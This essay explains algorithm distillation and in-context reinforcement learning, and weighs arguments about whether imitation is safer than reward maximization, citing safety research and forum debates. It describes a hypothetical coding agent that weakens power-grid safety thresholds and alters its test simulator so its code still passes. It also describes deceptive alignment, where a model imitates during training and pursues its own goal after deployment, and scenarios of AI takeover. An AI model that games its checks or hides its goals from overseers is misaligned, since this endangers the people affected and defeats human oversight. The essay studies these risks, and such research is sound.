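# Algorithm distillation and in-context reinforcement learning: what happens when a model imitates an optimizer

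## Imitation, reward maximization and extreme behavior

A model does in-context reinforcement learning when it earns more reward over repeated attempts at a task while its parameters stay fixed. One way to produce this is algorithm distillation, which Laskin, Wang and colleagues introduced in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). They trained a model to predict the actions that other agents had taken while learning, and the model then increased its own reward on new tasks.

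The result complicates an argument in AI safety that imitation is less likely than reward maximization to lead to extreme behavior. A system that maximizes a score can do strange and harmful things to raise it. Imitation seems milder because a system that copies ordinary behavior has no score of its own to raise, but if it copies an optimizer that is raising a score, it is much less clear what the copy will do.

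### Reward, return and policy

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. An agent observes its environment, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and repeats. Duan, Schulman and colleagues, in *RL²* (2016), for example, put an agent in a random maze and gave it +1 for reaching a target, −0.001 for hitting a wall and −0.04 for every time step. One attempt from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it. An agent that reaches the target after ten steps without touching a wall gets a return of about 0.6; one that wanders for twenty steps gets about 0.2. Researchers usually make later rewards count for a little less, so that the return is

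$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1.

An agent's policy maps its observations to probabilities over the available actions. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers called weights. The agent picks an action by running a forward pass through the network, which doesn't change the weights. To learn, it needs a backward pass, which computes how to adjust each weight so that actions that led to a high return become more probable. Training alternates between collecting experience and adjusting the weights. Many training algorithms use a policy improvement operator, a rule that takes experience with one policy and returns a better policy.

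All this is slow. According to Duan and colleagues, an agent at the time needed nearly 40 days of nonstop play to master a single Atari game, while the human player in the same comparison had two hours of practice.

### Learning in the weights and learning in context

A sequence model is a network that takes a sequence as input and gives probabilities for what comes next. In language models the sequence is text, but it can also be a record of observations, actions and rewards, from which the model predicts the next action. The context is the part of the sequence the model uses to make a prediction, and the context window is the maximum length of that part. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, has the whole window available at every step. A recurrent network, an older design, processes one item at a time and carries forward a running summary called its hidden state.

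A model can get better at a task in two ways. Training changes its weights, which Laskin and colleagues call in-weights learning. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, and the model behaves differently because its context contains something new, such as a few worked examples in a prompt. Laskin and colleagues also distinguish between learning from examples that someone else supplies and learning by trial and error. In-context reinforcement learning is in-context learning by trial and error. The context fills with the model's earlier attempts and the rewards they earned, and its later attempts improve.

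The usual hypothesis for why reward rises in context, as Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, is that the forward pass itself runs some reinforcement learning algorithm on the contents of the context. Rising reward alone does not establish this. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) count a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the search for a good design was done by the person who designed it. Under this definition, two models with identical reward curves could differ in whether they are optimizers, because that depends on their internal structure.

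### Two training objectives

Write $\theta$ for the weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they produce. Reinforcement learning looks for the weights that maximize the expected return,

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the average runs over episodes that the policy itself generates. Imitation starts instead from a record of what some other agent or process did. Call that agent or process the source, and the model in training the imitator. Training minimizes the log loss,

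$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the action the source took at step $t$ and $h_t$ is everything in the record up to that point. If the imitator gave the source's action a probability of 1, that step adds nothing to the loss. A probability of one half adds 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. Rewards may appear in $h_t$ as something for the imitator to read, but the loss gives no credit for earning them.

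*Select and Improve* (2026) gives the same two objectives for language models. Fine-tuning on example answers maximizes the log probability of those answers, while reinforcement learning maximizes the average score of the model's own answers. The source of the data matters because a model that trains on its own output can find a high-scoring answer that nobody demonstrated, and training will then make that answer more common.

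Imitation and reward maximization can lead to very different behavior, even on a machine with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0, and the source pulls the left one 70% of the time. The imitator with the lowest log loss also pulls left 70% of the time. Training a model to reproduce the source's probabilities is called distribution matching. The policy with the highest expected return always pulls left, and would do so even if the left lever's reward were only slightly higher.

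KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a source $q$ and an imitator $\pi$ it is $D(q \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a q(a) \log \frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)}$, which is zero when the two agree. The average log loss equals this divergence plus the source's entropy, which measures the source's own randomness. Training cannot change the entropy, so minimizing log loss is equivalent to minimizing the divergence, as *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) sets out. The order of the two distributions matters. $D(q \,\|\, \pi)$ grows without limit as the imitator's probability for something the source does falls to zero, so an imitator that never pulls the right lever has an infinite loss. Under the reversed divergence, $D(\pi \,\|\, q)$, the same imitator's loss is only 0.36. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the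 usual order as "mode covering", since the imitator must give some probability to everything in the demonstrations, and the reversed order as "mode seeking", since the imitator can concentrate on some of them.

Text generators show the same contrast. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, point out that a model trained only on a reward for nontoxic text can degenerate into producing one nonsensical sequence that is at least not toxic. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. They prove that the best policy under such a penalty gives each output $x$ a probability proportional to

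$$a(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $a(x)$ is the original model's probability, $r(x)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Take the 70% lever-puller as the original model. With $\beta = 1$ the best policy pulls left 86% of the time; with $\beta = 0.1$ it does so more than 99.99% of the time. The penalty gives a sliding scale between imitation and maximization, and practical systems sit somewhere along it. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, described all the cutting-edge language models of the time as reinforcement learning agents that a KL penalty holds near a purely predictive base model.

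Reward maximization can also teach a network to learn in context. In 2016, Duan and colleagues and, separately, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, gave recurrent networks their own past actions and rewards as input and trained them to maximize reward over a long run of attempts at each task. After training, the networks adapted to new tasks through their hidden state, with their weights frozen. Algorithm distillation reaches a similar ability with no reward in the training objective. On the hardest gambling task that Duan's group tried, with 50 levers and 500 pulls, the reward-trained network earned 438.9 on average, against 463.7 for the Gittins index, a strategy that is optimal in an idealized version of the problem. In a side experiment close to algorithm distillation, the group trained the same network to imitate Gittins play, and it matched the Gittins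 score.

### Why strong maximization ends in odd places

Designers can seldom write down everything they want, so they write down a measure of it. Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation* gives the example of an agent told to fill a cauldron. A person would add four buckets of water and stop. If the agent's score rises with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets score higher than four, and the highest-scoring plan floods the building. Capping the score does not obviously help. Suppose the agent gets 1 for at least four buckets and 0 for fewer. It can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that repeatedly refill the cauldron in case something goes wrong.

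Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general observation that maximizing some aspects of a situation tends to push every aspect the measure leaves out to an extreme value. The score doesn't include whether the floor stays dry, so a plan that gets the floor wet but scores slightly higher will be preferred. A search over a few ordinary plans may never find such a plan, but a search over a great many probably will.

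Behavior is extreme when it pushes a measured objective so far that it produces an unusual outcome its designers would reject. Flooding the building is extreme, while pouring four buckets is moderate. Skill alone does not make behavior extreme. A chess program that beats every human by playing good chess is moderate because its designers wanted it to win at chess. Clumsiness does not make behavior extreme either, since an agent that knocks over a bucket by accident was not pushing an objective.

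The cauldron is a thought experiment, but the effect has also been measured. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts the best-known example, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) optimized an agent increasingly hard against a learned reward model, a network that predicts human judgments. The reward model's score kept rising while true performance peaked and then fell, though "true" performance was judged by a second, fixed model standing in for people. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the turning point to the data used to fit the reward model. Early in training, high scores go with good work. Strong optimization then moves the system toward outputs that were rare in that data, where a high score no longer reliably indicates good work.

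In an analysis described by *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the gap between a measure and the true goal depends on how often the measure has very large errors, relative to the spread of the true goal. As large errors become more common, selecting harder on the measure first stops helping and eventually makes the true result worse. Strong maximization of an imperfect measure therefore tends to produce bad extremes, though a good enough measure can avoid them.

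Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are more pessimistic about highly capable agents. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that fully maximizes its proxy reward does worse than one acting with no knowledge of its environment, unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about the designers' preferences. In their example, a coding agent runs a power grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent acting at random could hardly get a code change accepted, let alone black out a region. The main theorem makes the strong assumption that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other, although they extend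 the result to outcomes that fall into similar clusters. They also prove that limited optimization can do better than none, so the problem is the degree of optimization.

### Two claims about imitation

Marklund and colleagues aim this argument at objectives that score outcomes. They distinguish these from objectives that score actions directly, such as training a system to imitate people. Log loss does not reward causing a flood unless the source caused floods. Concluding from this that imitation is a mild objective conflates two claims.

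One claim is that a moderate source is necessary for a moderate imitator, so a model trained to imitate an extreme source will be extreme. The other claim is that a moderate source is sufficient. Neither claim implies the other. For example, the first could be true and the second false if training on moderate behavior occasionally produced an extreme model. A developer who removes extreme behavior from the training data and takes no other precaution is relying on the second claim.

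To test necessity, researchers need sources that are extreme, or at least optimize an objective strongly, and must check whether the copy does the same. Algorithm distillation is a partial test because its sources do optimize, but on small tasks where more reward is just what the designers want. A faithful copy of an extreme source supports the claim, while a moderate copy counts against it, though the copy may be moderate only because the imitation is poor.

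Sufficiency is harder to support by experiment because it must hold for every moderate source and every situation the imitator might meet, including rare ones. A low average loss does not establish it. If an imitator puts 1% of its probability on actions the source would never take, and otherwise matches the source exactly, its log loss is only about 0.01 higher per step than a perfect imitator's, but over 500 steps it will almost certainly take at least one such action.

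It would help to bound the probability that the imitator causes things the source would not. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove such a bound for an imitator that can ask the demonstrator what to do and needs to ask less and less often. The bound covers events that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had acted the whole time. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue more broadly that advanced systems trained to imitate humans probably would not cause human extinction, and they reply to six published arguments that such systems could.

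## The case that imitation is a mild objective

People who regard imitation as a mild objective start from what log loss rewards. Suppose a source picks action $a$ with probability $q(a)$ and the imitator gives that action probability $\pi(a)$. Adding and subtracting $\log q(a)$ splits the imitator's expected loss into the source's entropy and the KL divergence from source to imitator:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim q}\big[-\log \pi(a)\big] \;=\; -\sum_a q(a) \log q(a) \;+\; \sum_a q(a) \log \frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

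Reward appears in neither term.

In this example, a source picks A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, on a task where A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0. The table shows the expected log loss of four imitators, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the average reward each would get per choice.

| Imitator's probability of A | Expected log loss | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.362 | 0.80 |
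| 90% | 0.325 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.470 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 0.692 | 0.999 |

The imitator's loss is lowest when it matches the source exactly. If it moves from picking A 90% of the time to 99%, its loss falls by 0.086 nats on the choices where the source picks A but rises by 0.230 on the choices where the source picks B, so its overall loss is higher even though it gets more reward. The losses would be the same if the reward for A were a million instead of 1.

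The direction of each training step shows the same thing. Write $\pi(A) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a number that the network outputs. The slope of the expected log loss in $z$ is $\pi(A) - 0.9$, so training raises $z$ when the imitator picks A too rarely, lowers it when the imitator picks A too often, and stops changing it when $\pi(A) = 0.9$. The slope of the expected reward is $\pi(A)(1-\pi(A))$ times the difference in reward between the two actions. This slope is always positive, so reward training keeps raising $z$, though more and more weakly as $\pi(A)$ approaches 1.

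In a long record, the same split applies at every step, given the steps before it. The source has already produced the whole record, so the imitator's outputs during training don't change what it sees next. Training therefore cannot favor an output because of its consequences. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call such training "consequence-invariant". Developers can lose this property in subtle ways. For instance, if they choose between versions of a model by their prediction errors after deployment, they favor versions whose outputs make the world easier to predict.

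### From matching to safety

Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher and co-author of that paper, has argued for years that imitating humans is safe. In his 2019 forum post *Just Imitate Humans?*, he proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and audio files, and recording what they typed in response. The people could be "happy humans who earnestly try to follow instructions". Developers would train a policy to imitate these responses, freeze it, and run many fast copies, which might then prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

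Cohen later entered an essay on the subject in a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It was one of two winners of a $25,000 third prize, out of 135 submissions, though Schukraft cautions that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Cohen revised the essay with Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind, and they published it in *AI Magazine* in November 2025.

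Their main argument is that a system that took total control over humanity and then let it die out would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and easy to tell apart from one. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. Training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from humans, and an advanced imitator will probably get close. Greater capability should make an imitator match humans more closely, whereas it makes a reward maximizer more dangerous.

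Pinsker's inequality limits how much more likely any event can be under the imitator than under the source. If the divergence between them over a whole episode is $D$, the difference in probability is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. With $D = 0.0002$, the imitator has at most a 1% chance of doing something in that episode that the source would never do.

But "easy to tell apart" suggests a stricter test than log loss. An examiner can identify an imitator from a single action that no human would take. Log loss depends only on the probability the imitator gave to what the source did, so a small chance of actions that the source never takes barely raises it. Under the reversed divergence, $D(\pi \,\|\, q)$, any such chance makes the loss infinite. A perfect imitator minimizes both measures, but they differ for a nearly perfect one, and actual imitators are at best nearly perfect.

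Cohen and Hutter limit their claim to extinction and to pure imitators. They consider agents that plan over the long term dangerous, and they want regulators to restrict those agents without burdening imitation. Language models trained under a KL penalty fall somewhere between pure imitators and long-term planners, and Cohen and colleagues found that the penalty does not reliably restrain them when the base model only predicts a trusted policy.

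Safe imitators might also arrive too late to help, because dangerous agents could come first. One commenter on the 2019 post argued that an imitator has to reproduce much about people that is irrelevant to the task, such as their quirks and typical mistakes, while a reward-trained agent models people only as closely as its goal requires. Cohen replied that the two would need roughly similar amounts of training, because an agent trying to take over the world would also have to model people's strategic reasoning. Neither Cohen nor the commenter had measurements of the training required.

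### Stories of a hijacked imitator

Cohen and Hutter spend most of their paper on the six opposing arguments. Two are Yudkowsky's, and the others come from Paul Christiano, David Krueger, Gwern Branwen, and Hubinger and colleagues. Christiano thinks only that his argument may be correct, and Branwen only that his scenario is plausible enough to discuss. In most of the six arguments, a subroutine inside the imitator takes over its behavior. Krueger's argument is about what kind of planner an imitator learns to be, so algorithm distillation is more directly relevant to it than to the others.

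In Branwen's scenario, a text imitator comes to treat its own output as the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continues the story to its usual end, an AI takeover. Cohen and Hutter answer that the human author of such a story does not know how to take over the world, so a faithful continuation would narrate a takeover without containing a plan that works. Their argument seems right about extinction, but if the model can run code and send messages, the character's clumsy attempts would be real, and a flawed plan can still do a lot of harm.

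Yudkowsky argued more recently, in 2023, that anything able to simulate a human doing means-end reasoning must itself be capable of means-end reasoning, and that this ability will find that controlling humans serves its ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning subroutine takes in a goal, a set of actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan without carrying it out. They add that an imitator only needs to simulate human planning, which is good but a bit lazy. The reply works against the idea of a subroutine with its own purposes, but it does not show that the imitator's outward behavior will be aimless. Whoever deploys an imitator as an agent carries out the actions it outputs, including those it copied from a planner.

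Yudkowsky's older argument, from 2008, is that good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to think about. Those decisions serve a goal, accuracy, and most goals are easier to reach with control over humanity. The rebuttal is that the choices of the subroutine making these decisions have so far affected only the computation around it, up to the moment when the prediction comes out. A model of the world in which its choices affect nothing else explains everything it has observed, and is simpler than one in which they also affect the outside world through the hardware. Knowing a lot about Earth would not favor the more complex model, because a description of Earth covers what the computer actually does and leaves out what would happen if the subroutine chose differently. This rebuttal is persuasive as long as training uses a fixed record. If a system's outputs shape the data it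 later trains on, the simpler model no longer fits so well.

Christiano's argument concerns an idealized predictor that weighs every possible explanation of its data. One explanation is that intelligent beings in another universe are broadcasting the data, hoping that someone is using it to make predictions and that they can eventually insert a well-timed mistake. Cohen and Hutter object that these beings would need some distribution over worlds worth exploiting to choose which one to broadcast. They claim it would be simpler for a predictor to assume that distribution directly and leave out the beings. This is true only if the distribution takes less space to describe than a universe whose inhabitants would work it out, which it may not, because short rules can have very complicated consequences. The dispute seems unresolved, and it is unclear how much it matters for neural networks, which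 do not weigh every possible explanation.

The argument with the most influence on AI safety is Hubinger and colleagues' argument about what they call deceptive alignment, in which a model with its own goal imitates well during training so that its weights aren't changed, then pursues the goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter note that the original paper's examples involve reinforcement learning agents, and they make two objections to extending the argument to imitators. First, the scheming part of the network would need to believe that it runs on a computer that will still exist after the next weight update, and that the later version of the network will still be "it". Neither belief helps it predict people. Second, another part of the network must already compute what a human would do, so the schemer's only useful job during training is to approve that part's output, and as they put it,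 "A rock could do that." Training would therefore tend to repurpose the schemer's weights to improve the predictions.

They concede that the second objection is not conclusive. It depends on the network's design and is harder to make when the schemer and the imitating part share weights. It gives a reason to expect training to gradually remove a schemer, but not to expect the removal to be complete before deployment. The first objection has weakened with time, because language models now train on a great deal of text about how language models are trained and deployed. Predicting that text requires much of the knowledge that the schemer was supposed to lack.

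Bengio and colleagues have a more general reply to worries about inner optimizers. They group possible predictors by their training loss and ask what share of each group is dangerous. Call the largest such share, before any training, $R$, and call the most that training can multiply it by $C$. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most

$$C \times R.$$

They expect $R$ to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors, such as wrongly judging each step in a related series to be harmless. They expect $C$ to stay modest because consequence-invariant training has no signal favoring those errors. The inequality is simple, and the argument depends on the two estimates, which they support with informal reasoning and have not measured in a trained network. The estimate of $C$ is also much less convincing if the source pursues goals in a coordinated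 way, because the data then contains coordinated behavior and training has a signal that favors it.

### Whether the source is acceptable

An imitator that matches its source is only as good as that source. The decomposition holds for every source, including one that picked A half the time at first and 99% of the time by the end, as it learned which action was rewarded. The imitator with the lowest loss would increase its rate of picking A in the same way.

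Cohen and Hutter take humans as the source to imitate, and their premise that humans are acceptable has drawn the sharpest criticism. In a 2024 forum discussion of their essay, Matthew Barnett agreed with their conclusion but rejected their reason for it. He argued that no human has taken control of humanity because none has been able to, so this record is weak evidence of what people, or a capable imitator, would do if they could. Vasco Grilo defended the essay, arguing that people care less about more wealth once they have a lot of it and usually gain power gradually, and that a good imitator would share both traits. Barnett doubted that the traits are so common and thought that many people would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they had the chance. He thought instead that imitators are probably safe because they will not be very powerful, an argument that would not apply to a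 powerful imitator.

Barnett seems to have the stronger argument. The safety argument depends on what people would do with abilities that nobody has had, and the historical record only covers what people have done without them. The second half of Cohen and Hutter's premise, that very few people would accept extinction, is better supported, though Geoffrey Miller objected in the same discussion that some people do want humanity to end and that someone could train an imitator on them.

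Cohen's original plan addresses Miller's objection because the developers choose who lives in the house. A model trained on text from the whole internet has no such protection. Bengio and colleagues, Cohen among them, write that pretraining on what humans have written "plausibly leads to imitating human drives", including self-preservation. They therefore propose a system that would treat most text as evidence that somebody made a claim and estimate whether the claim is true, instead of imitating the author by continuing the text. They agree that training on a fixed record is mild in itself, but they no longer consider ordinary human text safe to imitate.

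### Situations the source never faced

Expected log loss is an average over the histories that the source produced, so the imitator's behavior on any other history doesn't affect its loss. The safety argument requires the imitator to match the source on those other histories too.

The plan in *Just Imitate Humans?* would lead to new histories almost at once. Cohen was optimistic because the copies could run much faster than people and there could be very many of them, but no household has ever lived like that. Commenters objected that people themselves may not behave safely in extreme circumstances. They also argued that an imitator put in charge of other imitators would probably work out that it was one too, and might panic or develop ambitions. Cohen answered that the relevant question is what the real people would do if someone called them in to choose the next action, and that well-adjusted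 people would not end up killing everyone, however strange things got. He added that an imitator could get human values somewhat wrong without disaster, since complete indifference to human life would be a very large error. These answers are reasonable if the imitator still resembles those people in the strange situation, which the commenters doubted.

Cohen also suggested a safeguard in the discussion. The imitator keeps a set of hypotheses about the human policy, each with a probability, and acts on their weighted average. Before each action it estimates how much it would learn by seeing what the humans do. If the expected gain in information is above a threshold $\varepsilon$, the humans act; otherwise the imitator does. The expected gain is the weighted average of each hypothesis's divergence from the mixture. If the true policy is among the hypotheses and has weight $w$, it contributes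 $w \, D(\text{truth} \,\|\, \text{mixture})$ to that average, so whenever the imitator acts,

$$D(\text{truth} \,\|\, \text{mixture}) < \frac{\varepsilon}{w}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $w = 0.1$, the divergence on that action is below 0.01. In an unfamiliar situation, the hypotheses disagree, the expected gain is high, and the humans step in. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda later proved their bound for an imitator of this general kind.

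The safeguard has practical limitations. It assumes that the true policy is among the hypotheses, and Cohen acknowledged that there is no obvious way to measure an ordinary neural network's uncertainty between hypotheses. It also requires humans to keep up with the imitator. A commenter pointed out that people cannot review everything a much faster imitator has seen, and Cohen withdrew his suggestion that imitators could learn new skills from a textbook. He thought they could still do other tasks competently with humans reviewing only the last hundred or so actions and observations.

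When no human can step in, caution may be harder to transfer to new tasks than skill. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares agents that imitate a safe teacher with agents that imitate a teacher who does the same tasks but ignores safety. It tests them on a simple control problem with random disturbances, a simulated quadcopter that has to reach a target while avoiding risky regions or coping with disturbances, and customer-management work done by a LLaMA-3.2 language model. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but in all three settings the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. A developer who checked only the training tasks would have seen little sign of the problem. These agents are small by current standards, and a larger model with more varied demonstrations might do better.

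## The case that imitating an optimizer produces one

A model that has only memorized its source's actions has no basis for predicting what the source will do in a new situation. Suppose a model is trained on a year of turns made by a driver who crosses the same city every day. It could predict most of those turns from memory, but on the day a bridge first closes, it can predict her detour only by working out where she is going and which open roads lead there. One participant in a forum debate on imitation made the same point about goal-directed agents in general, arguing that an imitator seems to need the agent's own kind of computation to keep predicting it well in new situations.

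### Krueger's argument and the replies

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argued that a flexible model that favors simple solutions, if trained to imitate human decisions, should learn a good approximation of the process behind them, which involves planning. Because the approximation will not be exact, the model may plan toward aims that differ from the human's, and such a planner is likely to seek things that help with almost any aim, such as resources and control. The argument applies to any source, human or not, whose decisions look like the output of planning over a long horizon. Krueger later summarized the post as an argument that imitating a planner is especially likely to produce mesa-optimization, a term Hubinger and colleagues coined for the case where a learned model is itself an optimizer.

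The copy can go wrong by losing the source's limits. Suppose the source looks ten steps ahead, and every task in the record takes fewer than ten steps. A planner with no limit would have chosen the same actions, so both have the same log loss. The unlimited planner is slightly shorter to describe because it doesn't need the number ten, so a model biased toward simple solutions may learn it instead. The two planners would act differently only on longer tasks. In a later exchange, Krueger explained that the concern was superhuman planning, which is presumably simpler to describe than human planning.

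Cohen and Hutter reply that the data would rule out such a planner. If the optimal way to reach a goal usually involves taking control of humanity first, then no human has ever acted optimally. Even very thorough human work, like spending hours on the wording of a paper, is easy to distinguish from optimal action. In a few kinds of situation, every recorded action might happen to be optimal. But a predictor has to account for the whole record, and the hypothesis that people act optimally in those situations and like ordinary people everywhere else would be cumbersome. It is also unclear how anyone could assemble a record of only optimal actions, since people generally can't tell which actions are optimal.

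How well this reply works depends on whether the record contains situations where the two planners' predictions differ. Suppose the unlimited planner's description is 20 bits shorter, and each bit saved doubles its initial odds. It then starts out about a million times as probable as the limited planner. If their predictions never differ on the record, those odds stay the same. But suppose that in some situations the limited planner gives what the source did a probability of 100%, and the unlimited planner gives it 1%. Each such situation cuts the unlimited planner's odds by a factor of 100, so four of them leave the limited planner ahead by about 95 to 1.

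Cohen and Hutter's reply is strong against a planner set on taking over the world, because it would act differently from people in almost every situation. The reply is weaker against a planner that looks somewhat further ahead than people do, or gives somewhat less weight to side effects, because the difference may rarely show up in ordinary records of human behavior.

When another participant in the later exchange made the same elimination argument, Krueger called it a very good one but doubted that neural networks learn by weighing hypotheses in this way. Krueger suggested that a network learns in leaps. It might first discover the general idea of planning and only later add the limits and shortcuts that make planning human, which leaves a dangerous period in between. Cohen and Hutter answer a similar idea, which they do not attribute to Krueger, that a messy system might settle on an explanation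 close to the right one. They say that training scores each explanation by its own fit to the data, so if a small change would produce a better one, an advanced algorithm will probably make it. That seems right about the end of a long training run on varied data, but a developer who stopped early could still deploy a network from the dangerous period.

Krueger also listed three possible counterarguments. If a human acts on information that the imitator doesn't have, the imitator's solution may look very different from the human's planning. The errors in the copy may be fairly harmless. And developers could use only models that cannot represent planning. Krueger ends the post quite unsure how much the issue matters.

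Nobody in these exchanges had an experiment, but algorithm distillation provides one for a closely related claim. The algorithms it imitates learn by trial and error, mostly without planning, and the experiment tests whether a model that predicts their actions will learn by trial and error too.

### How algorithm distillation works

Whatever goes on inside an agent, its actions are a function of what has happened to it so far. Laskin and colleagues, a team at DeepMind, built their method on this observation. They call a policy an algorithm if it takes a long history as its input:

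$$P: \mathcal{H} \cup \mathcal{O} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A}).$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of histories of observations, actions and rewards, $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of observations, and $\Delta(\mathcal{A})$ is the set of probability distributions over actions. "Long" means long enough to span learning updates, usually several episodes. A reinforcement learning algorithm fits this definition. In the same spot of the same maze, it acts differently after 500 episodes than after five because its history is different. If an algorithm is a kind of policy, a model can imitate it like any other policy.

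The method has three steps.

1. **Data collection.** The researchers pick a task at random, train a new reinforcement learning agent on it until the agent has mastered it, and save everything the agent observed, did and received, in order. They repeat this for many tasks.
2. **Training.** They draw random stretches of these histories, each long enough to cover several episodes, and train a transformer to predict every action from what came before it.
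3. **Rollout.** They freeze the weights and put the model in a new task with an empty context. The model picks an action, the environment returns a reward and a new observation, and all of these go into the context. When the context is full, the oldest steps drop out.

The training loss is the usual log loss for imitation, added up over $N$ histories of length $T$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \,\big|\, h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big),$$

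where $(n)$ marks the history, and the model sees the record up to the previous step plus the current observation $o_t^{(n)}$. Some earlier sequence models, such as Decision Transformer, take a desired return as an extra input, so a user can ask them for a high score. Algorithm distillation has no such input, and during training the model never acts in an environment at all.

### Why the best prediction is a better policy

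The imitator with the lowest possible log loss matches its source's probabilities at every step. In *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) derive this for learning histories, for every record the source could produce. If the source plays better in its 300th episode than in its 299th, so does the ideal imitator, given the same record. The derivation does not show what a real network will do on a new task after training on a limited number of others.

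Whether a model learns to predict the source's improvement also depends on how much doing so lowers the loss. Suppose the source chose the better of two actions 50% of the time, on average, over the record in the model's context, and now chooses it 60% of the time. A model that repeats the average predicts 50%, and its expected loss is 0.020 nats per choice higher than that of a model that predicts 60%. If the context is so short that the source has improved by only one percentage point, the difference is just 0.0002 nats. For small improvements, the difference grows with the square of the improvement, so a tenth of the improvement gives a hundredth of the training signal. Training on short contexts therefore does almost nothing to teach a model more than copying the behavior in its context.

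The task is harder when the source learns by adjusting weights, because those weights never appear in the record. Krueger raised the imitator's lack of this information as a possible counterargument. The model has to infer the source's current policy from its recent behavior, then predict how the next updates will change it. Laskin and colleagues argue that a model that does both has learned a policy improvement operator.

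During a rollout, the model predicts each action from a context that includes its own earlier actions and their results. It starts out acting like an untrained agent, which mostly means exploring. Once a reward appears in the context, the continuation that best fits the training histories is one where the agent returns to the rewarded spot more often. The model acts that way, its better attempts enter the context, and the best prediction is then a further improvement. The model doesn't need to prefer reward for this loop to work. By the same logic, a model trained on histories with their episodes in reverse order should get worse with practice.

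### The test with ten levers

Laskin and colleagues began with a machine that has 10 levers and allows 100 pulls. The source was Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), a classic strategy for such problems. In its standard form, UCB gives each lever $a$ the score

$$\bar r_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the lever's average reward so far, $n_a$ is how often UCB has pulled it, $t$ is the total number of pulls and $c$ is a constant. It then pulls the lever with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for levers that it has seldom tried. For example, take $c = 1$ and ten pulls so far. A lever that has averaged 0.6 over eight pulls scores 1.14, and a lever that has averaged 0.5 over two pulls scores 1.57, so UCB tries the second one again.

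The researchers skewed the training tasks so that rewards favored odd-numbered levers 95% of the time, then reversed the skew at test to favor even-numbered levers equally often. They compared algorithm distillation with RL², Duan and colleagues' method of training a network directly for reward. Both learned reliably on tasks like those in training. On the reversed tasks, only algorithm distillation did, and it performed nearly as well as UCB.

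This result fits the two training objectives. A network trained for reward does better if it favors odd-numbered levers, because those usually gave rewards in training. UCB chooses levers by their record of pulls and payouts, regardless of their numbers, so a model that favored odd-numbered levers would predict UCB less accurately. The imitator seems to have learned UCB's way of using evidence, which still worked on the switched tasks. Tasks that rewarded even-numbered levers were rare in training but not absent, so the result shows good use of unusual experience, not generalization to something entirely new.

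Ma and colleagues later distilled UCB again, from 1,000 training tasks, and their models also learned to play new lever tasks well.

### Dark rooms and a water maze

The remaining tests used reinforcement learning agents as sources, in environments where the agent cannot see its goal.

| Environment | What the agent must find | Steps per episode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | A goal in a 9×9 room, with a reward each time it gets there | 20 | A3C |
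| Dark Room (Hard) | A goal in a 17×17 room, with a single reward | 20 | A3C |
| Dark Key-to-Door | A key and then a door in a 9×9 room, with one reward for each | 50 | A3C |
| Watermaze | A hidden platform in a 3D maze, seen as 72×96-pixel images | 50 | DQN |

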